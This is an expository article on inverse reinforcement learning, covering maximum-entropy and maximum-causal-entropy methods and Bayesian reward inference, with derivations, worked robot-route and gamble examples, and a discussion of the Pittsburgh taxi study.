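# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian reward inference from preferences

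## Background: inferring a reward function from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that describes what they are trying to achieve. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning estimates this function from demonstrations, in which a person carries out the task. Bayesian inference from preferences estimates it from comparisons, in which a person judges which of two ways of doing the task is better.

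*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents inverse reinforcement learning as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimising and to teach a machine a skill by example. Teaching by example matters because people who are good at a task often cannot state its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses motorway driving as its example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could specify how much weight to give each of these factors.

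Copying a driver's actions generalises poorly to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot has only memorised the turns, it cannot choose one at a junction the expert never visited, but if it has learned that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) cites a helicopter controller among the early successes. Its designers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used those preferences to train the controller to perform advanced manoeuvres.

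### States, actions and feature counts

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite in a task that never ends. For a short task with a definite end, γ = 1 is often good enough.

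A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from the start of a task to its end produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. A trajectory therefore depends on chance in the environment as well as on the actions chosen, unless the environment is deterministic.

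In the inverse problem the observer typically knows everything in the process except R. Searching over all possible reward functions is hopeless without some structure, and the common choice is a linear one. The designer picks k measurable features φ(s, a), such as "the car is in the middle lane" or "the car has just hit something", and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a).

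The unknowns are now the k reward weights θ. The feature counts of a trajectory τ are the discounted sum of its features, f(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ). Because the sum is linear, the reward of the whole trajectory is θ·f(τ), so different trajectories with the same feature counts earn the same reward. Similarly, if μ(π) is the average feature counts of the trajectories that a policy π produces, the expected reward of π is θ·μ(π), and policies with the same μ have the same expected reward. An observer estimates the expert's μ by averaging the feature counts of N demonstrated trajectories.

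Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, because a feature can be any function of state and action. The weak point is the list of features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that features inevitably miss some factors that the expert cared about, and estimating θ more carefully cannot recover a factor that has no feature.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

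Suppose that the expert behaves optimally. Then the true weights satisfy

θ·μ(expert) ≥ θ·μ(π) for every policy π,

and it seems natural to look for the θ that satisfies all these inequalities. Unfortunately θ = 0 does. If every state and action earns nothing, all policies tie at zero, so whatever the expert did was optimal. A reward of 7 at every step works equally well when the task goes on for ever or always lasts the same number of steps. (When the expert can end the task early, a constant reward does favour some behaviour, since it pays to stay longer.) Multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the best policy where it was, too.

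The full extent of the trouble is visible in a condition that Ng and Russell found and that Oh (2026), in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the definition of optimality. Take rewards that depend only on the state, and collect them in a vector R. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and V the vector of expected future reward from each state. Being in a state yields its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The expert is optimal exactly when no other action a, with transition matrix Pₐ, leads to better states on average:

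(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a.

These inequalities are linear in R with zero on the right-hand side, so the zero reward satisfies them, and so does the sum of any two solutions. The rewards that explain the behaviour therefore form a cone, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the feasible set.

Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, and collecting more demonstrations does not fix it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat Russell's 1998 observation that the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Plausible rewards can fit the same behaviour, as well as trivial ones such as zero. A man who cycles to work every day may want the exercise, want to save the fare, or hate buses. All three motives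 explain his cycling now, but if the bus became free, only the wish to save the fare would give him a reason to switch. This ambiguity is a problem because the reason for inferring a reward function, rather than copying the behaviour, was to handle new circumstances.

### Two early answers

Ng and Russell added a tie-breaker. Among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, their method picks one that makes that policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. They showed how to compute this choice by linear programming, a standard and fast technique. The size of the rewards needs a cap, because doubling them would otherwise double the margin. Ng and Russell described such tie-breakers as heuristics, and the cyclist's real motive need not be the one that separates cycling most sharply from taking the bus.

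Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true weights and aimed for behaviour as good as the expert's. Their argument is short. Suppose a policy π has expected feature counts within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any weights θ of length at most 1,

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the difference in expected reward, and the first step uses the fact that a dot product never exceeds the product of the vectors' lengths. The bound holds for all such θ, so it holds for the expert's own weights, whatever they are. If the feature counts match exactly, the expected rewards are equal.

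To find a matching policy, their algorithm starts from an arbitrary one. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. Choosing one of the collected policies at random at the start of each trajectory, with suitable probabilities, then gives feature counts within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure stops after a limited number of rounds, and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for it to succeed with probability 1 − δ. With five features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 on totals that cannot exceed 10, and 95% confidence, that comes to about 21,000 demonstrations. This number is enough even in the worst case, and an easy task may need far fewer. They also showed that if missing features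 make the linear formula misstate the true reward, the loss of performance is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

The method produces a mixture of policies, which can match the expert's average feature values without ever behaving as she does. For example, if speed is a feature and the expert always drives at 50 km/h, a mixture that chooses between 30 and 70 km/h by coin toss matches her average speed. Many other mixtures would match it too. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) kept the matching condition and its guarantee, and used the principle of maximum entropy to choose one distribution over behaviour.

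### Choosers who make mistakes

Abbeel and Ng did not require the expert to be optimal, but they guarantee only that the learner does about as well as the expert. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. Under strict optimality, a single mistake by the expert can rule out her true reward weights. The same assumption implies that someone who takes different routes on two identical mornings values both routes equally. A model of choice that allows for error avoids these problems and makes inferring the reward a problem of probabilistic inference.

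The model that both the maximum-entropy and the Bayesian method use is the Boltzmann choice model. It assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

P(option i) = exp(βRᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ).

The partition function Z is the sum over all the options, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options' rewards differ by 1, she chooses at random at β = 0, picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, and picks it more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The model is attractive because mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. Whether people make mistakes in this way is an empirical question.

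Given such a model, an observer can ask how probable the observed choices would be if the weights were θ. That probability, read as a function of θ, is the likelihood. One way to estimate θ is to take the value that makes the likelihood largest. The Bayesian way also uses a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each θ was before any data came in. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data:

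P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ).

Suppose there are only two possible settings of the weights, and both are equally plausible at first. If the person's choice had probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, the posterior probabilities are 80% and 20%. If she independently makes the same choice again, they become 94% and 6%. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this scheme to demonstrations. The output is a distribution over reward functions, so ambiguity in the data appears as spread in the posterior, whereas a tie-breaking rule would hide it.

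Allowing for error also weakens the case for the all-zero reward. If every option is worth nothing, the Boltzmann model predicts random choice, so consistent choices are evidence against that reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about the maximum-entropy framework, where a constant reward no longer fits every behaviour. Allowing for error does not remove the rest of the ambiguity. *Closed-Form Reward Centroids* defines feasible sets for a perfect expert and two kinds of error-prone expert, and in each case the behaviour does not determine a unique reward.

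### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person carried out. As evidence, it is a choice from everything the person could have done instead. This huge set of alternatives makes the choice informative, but it also means that Z runs over all possible trajectories, and calculating Z takes most of the computing effort. Demonstrations may already exist as recordings; Arora and Doshi mention a public data set of cars on motorways. But somebody must be able to do the task tolerably well, and few people can do tasks such as flying a helicopter upside down.

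Comparing two trajectories requires less of a person than demonstrating the task, because she only has to judge which is better. There are two options, so the normalising constant Z has two terms. The questioner chooses both options and can therefore ask about situations that no demonstrator would enter. However, each answer carries at most one bit of information.

Either kind of data bears on θ, which describes what the person wants more or less of and how they would trade one thing against another. A safety constraint differs in that it rules out such trades. Abbeel and Ng's driving features include whether the car has just hit another, and a linear reward gives a collision a weight like any other feature. If a collision has weight −1,000 and each minute saved has weight 1, then saving 1,001 minutes justifies a crash. Many people would instead describe their attitude to collisions as a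 limit that no saving of time can justify crossing. The constrained Markov decision process formalises that attitude by maximising reward while keeping expected totals, such as the number of collisions, below fixed limits.

### A robot with three routes

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a hazard in the middle, such as a spill, and its operator can choose from three routes. Each route has two features, the progress the robot makes and the number of hazards it crosses.

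| Route | What the robot does | Progress | Hazards crossed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cuts through the hazard | 2 | 1 | 2θ₁ + θ₂ |
| B | goes round it | 1 | 0 | θ₁ |
| C | stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewards are not discounted, and the robot always follows the route the operator picks. The weight on progress is θ₁ and the weight on hazards is θ₂, which is negative if the operator dislikes hazards. An observer knows the feature counts in the table but not the weights. The observer can learn about the weights by watching which route the operator picks or by asking the operator which of two routes is better.

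## How the maximum-entropy method recovers reward weights

Many different patterns of behaviour match an expert's average feature counts. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that do so, Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P is

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all trajectories are equally likely. A matching distribution with less entropy than it could have favours some trajectories over others for no reason that the feature counts supply.

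Suppose the operator of the robot with three routes chooses route A (through the hazard) once, route B (round it) six times and route C (staying put) three times. Average progress is 0.8 and the average number of hazards is 0.1. If an observer recorded only progress, more than one distribution over routes would match the 0.8 average. Following A 40% of the time and otherwise staying put matches it, with an entropy of 0.67. Following B 80% of the time and otherwise staying put also matches it, with an entropy of 0.50. The maximum-entropy distribution that matches it is 24% A, 32% B and 44% C. Its entropy is 1.07, slightly below the 1.10 of three equally likely routes.

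If the observer also recorded hazards, the feature constraints alone would determine the route probabilities. Matching 0.1 hazards requires route A 10% of the time, matching the progress then requires B 60% of the time, and C gets the remaining 30%. Realistic tasks have far more trajectories than features, so matching the features leaves the trajectory probabilities mostly undetermined, and the entropy rule is needed to determine the rest.

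### From entropy to an exponential

Assume for now that the environment is deterministic. Write f̄ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The task is to maximise H(P) subject to

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective after multiplying it by an unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier. Here there is one multiplier for each feature, collected in a vector θ, and one more, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

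L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) × exp(λ − 1). The second factor is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it has to be 1/Z, where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)). Therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

Entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the only maximum.

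The result is the Boltzmann choice model, with whole trajectories as the options and θ·f(τ) as the reward of each. The entropy problem contained no reward, and the multipliers were introduced only to enforce the match. They are interpreted as reward weights because they occupy the same place in the formula as the reward weights in the choice model. Only the product βθ affects the probabilities, so the inverse temperature β is conventionally set to 1 and does not appear.

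Each multiplier also measures how sensitive the highest attainable entropy is to its constraint. If the demonstrations had shown slightly more progress on average, that entropy would have changed by −θ₁ per extra unit of progress. If a feature's weight is zero, the distribution would have matched that feature's average even without its constraint.

Conversely, every distribution of this exponential form is the maximum-entropy distribution for some set of feature averages, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. Maximizing entropy and assuming Boltzmann choice therefore lead to the same family of models.

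### The same weights from maximum likelihood

The derivation gives the form of the answer but not the value of θ. To find it, start from the other end. Assume the Boltzmann model and look for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-likelihood, averaged over the demonstrations, is

ℓ(θ) = θ·f̄ − log Z(θ).

The first term rises as θ puts more reward on what the expert did. The second falls as θ makes the alternatives attractive too. The derivative of log Z is

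∇ log Z(θ) = Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

which is the average feature counts that the model expects. Calling that average E_θ[f], the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇ℓ(θ) = f̄ − E_θ[f],

or observed minus expected feature counts. If the expert crossed fewer hazards than the model expects, the weight on hazards should go down. The gradient is zero exactly when the two averages agree, and that is the matching condition of the entropy problem. Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood therefore lead to the same θ. Because the counts match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal expected reward carries over.

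Differentiating once more gives minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. Covariance matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so ℓ is concave. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adds a small multiple of the gradient to θ, therefore cannot get stuck on a lower peak. If two features always rise and fall together, like distance in miles and distance in kilometres, ℓ can have a flat ridge, and the data then determine only the features' combined effect. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a later review of the method by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, names concavity as an advantage over models that apply the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time. The likelihood of those models can have several peaks.

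The likelihood view also covers more kinds of reward than the entropy view. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a neural network can replace the linear reward in the likelihood. The entropy argument no longer applies in that case, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the linear version, with the same gradient.

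With finitely many demonstrations, f̄ is only an estimate of the expert's true averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the bound on the estimation error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. To handle noisy averages, it describes matching them only within the margin of error, which amounts to maximising the likelihood minus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

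### Fitting ten demonstrations

The operator's ten choices give f̄ = (0.8, 0.1). At θ = (0, 0), every route has probability one third, so the expected progress is 1 and the expected number of hazards is 0.33. The gradient is (0.8 − 1, 0.1 − 0.33) = (−0.2, −0.23). The table shows two steps of gradient ascent, adding the whole gradient each time, and then the final answer.

| | θ₁ (progress) | θ₂ (hazards) | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Gradient |
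|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | (−0.20, −0.23) |
| After one step | −0.20 | −0.23 | 22.6% | 34.8% | 42.6% | (0.00, −0.13) |
| After two steps | −0.20 | −0.36 | 20.5% | 35.8% | 43.7% | (0.03, −0.10) |
| At the maximum | 0.69 | −2.48 | 10% | 60% | 30% | (0, 0) |

The first step wrongly makes progress look undesirable. The model initially gives route A, which has the most progress, far too high a probability, so lowering either weight improves the fit. Once the hazard weight has fallen far enough to make A unlikely, the model's expected progress is too low, and the progress weight θ₁ begins to rise.

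With so few routes, the weights can also be calculated directly from the route probabilities. Route B is twice as likely as C, so θ₁ = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Route A is a third as likely as C, so 2θ₁ + θ₂ = log(1/3) ≈ −1.10, which gives θ₂ ≈ −2.48. Under these weights, crossing one hazard is as bad as losing about 3.6 units of progress.

The hazard weight depends heavily on a single choice. If the operator had taken A twice and B five times, the fitted weights would be about (0.51, −1.43). If the operator had never taken A, the likelihood would keep rising as θ₂ fell, and the best-fitting hazard weight would be minus infinity. Two weights can reproduce any three non-zero proportions, so the perfect match in the last row is not evidence for the model.

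### Counting visits without listing trajectories

Computing the gradient requires E_θ[f], an average over all trajectories. There are usually too many to list: a driver who can turn three ways at each of 20 junctions has about 3.5 billion possible routes. The method instead calculates the expected number of visits to each state under the model, using two passes over the states.

The backward pass computes Z(s), the sum of exponentiated rewards over all trajectories that start in state s and run to the end of the task. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the factor for the first action can come out in front of everything that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues write the result as a recursion, which in a deterministic environment is

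Z(s) = Σₐ exp(θ·φ(s, a)) × Z(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1, and works back. It gives the probability of each action at the same time:

P(a | s) = exp(θ·φ(s, a)) × Z(s′) / Z(s).

The forward pass then places probability one on the starting state and, at each step, splits it among the actions in these proportions and moves it forward. Adding up the probability that passes through each state and action gives the expected number of visits to each. Multiplying these expected visits by the features and summing gives E_θ[f].

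In the robot example, suppose the operator first decides whether the robot should set off and then, at the edge of the spill, whether it should go through or round. At the fitted weights, the exponentiated rewards are 1/3 for going through, 2 for going round and 1 for staying put. The backward pass gives Z = 1/3 + 2 = 7/3 at the edge of the spill and Z = 7/3 + 1 = 10/3 at the start. The robot therefore sets off with probability (7/3)/(10/3) = 70%, and at the spill it goes through with probability (1/3)/(7/3) = 1/7. The forward pass sends 70% of the probability to the spill and splits it into 10% through and 60% round. Expected hazards are 0.1 and expected progress is 2 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8, as they should be.

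The computation grows with the number of states, actions and time steps, not with the number of trajectories. But it must be repeated at every step of gradient ascent, because each change to θ changes Z.

Loops can make Z infinite. Suppose a driver at a junction can circle either of two blocks and return, with a reward of −0.5 per circuit. The 2ⁿ ways of making n circuits together add 2ⁿ × exp(−0.5n), or about 1.21ⁿ, to Z. This term grows with n, so the sum is infinite even though every reward is negative. With a reward of −1 per circuit, the sum is finite. When the demonstrations reach their destination, the weights that maximise the entropy give a finite Z, but the search for them may try weights that make Z infinite. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that when the model was fitted to road networks, the error jumped suddenly as rewards came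 close to zero.

### Label bias

The main probabilistic alternative in 2008 was the action-based model behind Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that a person in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the reward from taking a and then acting as well as possible. Q*(s, a) therefore includes only the best continuation after a, whereas Z(s′) sums over all continuations.

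*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference between the action-based and maximum-entropy models with a figure showing three equally good routes between two places. Routes 1 and 2 start with the same turn and separate later, while route 3 is separate from the beginning. The best route after each opening turn is equally good, so the action-based model gives each turn a probability of 50%. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because the turn towards routes 1 and 2 leads to two trajectories and so has twice the weight of the other turn.

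This effect is called label bias, a name from research on labelling sequences such as text. The action-based model divides probability separately at each junction, so a route with few branches gets too much. The bias can even make a worse route more probable than a better one. If route 3 is worse than the other two by 0.3 units of reward, the action-based model gives it 43% and the two better routes 29% each. The maximum-entropy model gives it 27% and the others 36.5% each. The action-based probabilities also change on the return trip, when the driver meets the junctions in a different order.

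People do not necessarily choose in equal thirds, even though that may be the consistent answer. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick a route to a goal on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good route on the left and a mirror image of it on the right, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more routes on the right, as short as the first. The Boltzmann model counts each route as a separate option and predicts that the share going left should drop to 23%, but 41% of the 37 people in that group went left, which was significantly more. They seem to have treated the similar routes almost as one option. This was a small study of a very simple task, but it is evidence against equal thirds when routes 1 and 2 look much alike. The action-based model would do better in that case partly by luck, since it groups routes by where they branch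 and not by how similar they are.

The list of options affects the fitted weights as well as the predictions. Suppose the robot can go round the hazard on the left or on the right, and the observer counts these as two routes, each with a progress of 1. The operator's ten choices are the same as before, with six of them going round. The fit now gives each way round a probability of 30%, the same as staying put, so θ₁ is zero and θ₂ is −1.10. The operator now appears indifferent to progress, although the same choices gave progress a positive weight when the observer counted going round as one route.

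### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey tested their method on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered 12 weeks, with more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, and they split it into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The road network had over 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. The features were 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations.

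To save time, the researchers fitted the model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. They then gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its prediction with the route the driver took.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
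| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin, a descendant of Ng and Russell's tie-breaker, does poorly when no weights make the demonstrated routes clearly better than the alternatives, as happens with imperfect drivers. The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure, but its lead over the action-based model was small. The fourth row gives the fairest comparison of the weights themselves, because it uses the action-based model's weights but not its biased probabilities. The maximum-entropy model leads that row by about one percentage point of distance. The log probabilities differ by more; if the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical test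 route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did.

Better features improved predictions more than the better choice model had. When Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion, the share of route distance matched rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips matched by at least 90%. The fastest-route baseline matched 72.5% of the distance in that test, almost the same as before, so the two tests were probably about equally hard.

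A model of whole routes can also predict a driver's destination. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination given the trip so far is proportional to its prior probability times Z(current position) / Z(start), where both sums are over routes to that destination. If a driver has gone west, the ratio is small for an eastern destination because the trip so far is a poor start to a route there.

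Later studies only partly support these results. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compared the same three approaches on driving routes in nine metropolitan areas. With a linear reward, the maximum-entropy model predicted 45.2% of trips exactly, compared with 42.4% for a maximum-margin method, so allowing for error still improved predictions. The action-based model also predicted 45.2%, so removing label bias gave no gain on this measure.

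Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the two passes of the 2008 algorithm only approximate the expected visits in some environments with random transitions. They say the original authors confirmed that the algorithm is approximate. They wrote an exact version that handles demonstrations of different lengths, and tested both versions on taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact version predicted withheld trips better than a shortest-route baseline, but the 2008 algorithm did much worse than the baseline. The Pittsburgh team had limited its model to reasonably good routes, which may explain why it did not have the same problem.

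### What the entropy principle justifies

There is a precise argument for maximum entropy as a way of forecasting, which Gleave and Toyer describe as a game. A forecaster announces a distribution over trajectories. An adversary then picks the true distribution, which may be any that matches the known feature counts, and the forecaster pays minus the logarithm of the probability given to the trajectory that occurs. If the forecaster announces the maximum-entropy distribution P*, the expected payment is

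−Σ P(τ) log P*(τ) = log Z(θ) − θ·f̄,

whichever matching distribution P the adversary picks, because P enters only through its feature averages. Any other forecast costs more than this if the truth happens to be P*. Maximum entropy therefore has the smallest worst-case cost, and a forecaster who knows nothing but the feature averages has a good reason to use it.

This argument does not depend on how the person chose. To read θ as the person's own weights, we must also assume that the person follows the Boltzmann model over the options on the observer's list and that the features include everything they care about. Maximum likelihood is then an ordinary way to estimate the weights. Gleave and Toyer call this reading "(somewhat) justified" because the recursion for action probabilities resembles the standard equations for optimal planning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the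 entropy derivation as one of several justifications for Boltzmann choice, along with a rival from marketing research in which people add random errors to the value of each option and then pick the best.

The method maximises the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and returns a single θ. Descriptions sometimes blur the difference between uncertainty about behaviour and uncertainty about the reward. Gammelli and colleagues introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, and Snoswell and colleagues speak of the most non-committal reward. The inferred reward can be wrong even when the forecast of behaviour is cautious. The observer who recorded only the robot's progress arrived at 24% A, 32% B and 44% C, the most cautious forecast available. The corresponding progress weight is −0.30, so this observer would conclude that the operator dislikes progress. When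 hazards are included as a feature, the same ten choices give a progress weight of +0.69.

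## Random dynamics and large problems

The derivation of the maximum-entropy formula assumed that each action has one certain outcome. For environments with chance in them, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the exponentiated reward of a trajectory by the probability of the chance events along it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·f(τ)) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

This makes a trajectory that needs an unlikely event less likely, as it should, but a large enough reward can outweigh the small probability. The model then overestimates how often people get lucky.

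Suppose a person can take a safe option worth 1 or gamble on a fair coin, winning 3 or losing 5. The gamble is worth −1 on average. The table compares the 2008 formula with its later replacement, maximum causal entropy.

| Outcome | Reward | Weight in the 2008 formula | Probability, 2008 formula | Probability, maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | e¹ = 2.72 | 21.3% | 88.1% |
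| Gamble and win | 3 | 0.5 × e³ = 10.04 | 78.7% | 6.0% |
| Gamble and lose | −5 | 0.5 × e⁻⁵ = 0.003 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

Under the 2008 formula, the person gambles 79% of the time and almost never loses. No policy could achieve this, because the gamble wins only half the time.

The error carries over to the inferred reward. If an observer knows what the safe option and the win are worth and sees the person gamble 12% of the time, no estimate of the loss fits that behavior. However bad the loss is, the 2008 formula predicts gambling at least 78.7% of the time, because a worse loss raises the probability it assigns to winning a gamble. An observer who could also adjust the other rewards would have to conclude that the person cares less about winning than they actually do.

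Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey identified the cause in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Moving the probability inside the exponential adds log 0.5 = −0.69 to the reward, so the model treats a win as an outcome the person can choose by giving up 0.69 units of reward. The win then has a value of 2.31, which is higher than that of the safe option. Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme example, in which a shortcut leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or −100, and a longer route always leads to a reward of 1. If the discount factor is small enough, the formula favours the shortcut.

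Snoswell and colleagues call the original derivation for random environments heuristic. They replace it with one that minimises a KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The new derivation justifies the formula better but doesn't change its prediction for the gamble.

### Maximum causal entropy

The remedy is to maximise only the randomness that comes from the person. The entropy of whole trajectories is the sum of two parts, the randomness of the environment's transitions and the randomness of the actions. Tossing the coin adds log 2 = 0.69 to the environment's part, so a method that maximises the total has a bias towards gambling whatever the stakes. Causal entropy is the other part alone:

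H(A‖S) = Σₜ γᵗ H(Aₜ | Sₜ),

where Aₜ and Sₜ are the action and state at time t, and H(Aₜ | Sₜ) is the entropy of the action once the state is known. The word "causal" refers to what each action may depend on, which is only what has happened so far. Ordinary conditional entropy would also take later states as known. In the gamble, those later states reveal which option the person took, so the conditional entropy would be zero however unpredictable the choice had been.

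The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature counts. The transition probabilities are now fixed facts about the environment. The reward weights θ enter as Lagrange multipliers, as before, and the solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′,

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a,

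π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q(s, a), the soft value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward θ·φ(s, a) plus the average soft value V(s′) of the next state, discounted by γ. V(s) combines the values of all the actions available in s. The last line is the Boltzmann choice model applied to Q, since exp(V(s)) is the sum that makes the action probabilities add up to one. In a task with a definite end, V is zero after the last step, and the other values can be computed by working backwards in time.

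The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner, uses the largest Q(s, a) instead of the logarithm of the sum. The soft value is always somewhat higher. If two actions are each worth 1, the ordinary value of the state is 1 and the soft value is 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69. The difference is the entropy of choosing between them. In general, the soft value V(s) is the expected reward plus the causal entropy, both counted from s onwards.

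In the gamble, Q is 1 for the safe option and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1 for the coin toss. Then V = log(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 1.13, and the probability of gambling is exp(−1 − 1.13) = 12%. An observer who sees the person gamble 12% of the time can now infer the loss of −5. This assumes that people judge a gamble by its average reward. If someone turned the gamble down because they disliked uncertainty, the observer would infer a worse loss than the real one.

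The two models differ in how they combine the possible outcomes of an action. Maximum causal entropy averages V(s′). The 2008 formula averages exp(V(s′)) and then takes the logarithm, which gives the best outcomes far too much influence. The two calculations agree when there is only one possible outcome. In that case, if there is also no discounting, V(s) is the logarithm of the partition function Z(s) from the deterministic case.

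Fitting works as before, except that the soft Bellman equations replace the backward pass. The worst-case guarantee for forecasting still holds for a forecaster who predicts each action from what has happened so far. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the 2008 approach has no such guarantee when the environment is random.

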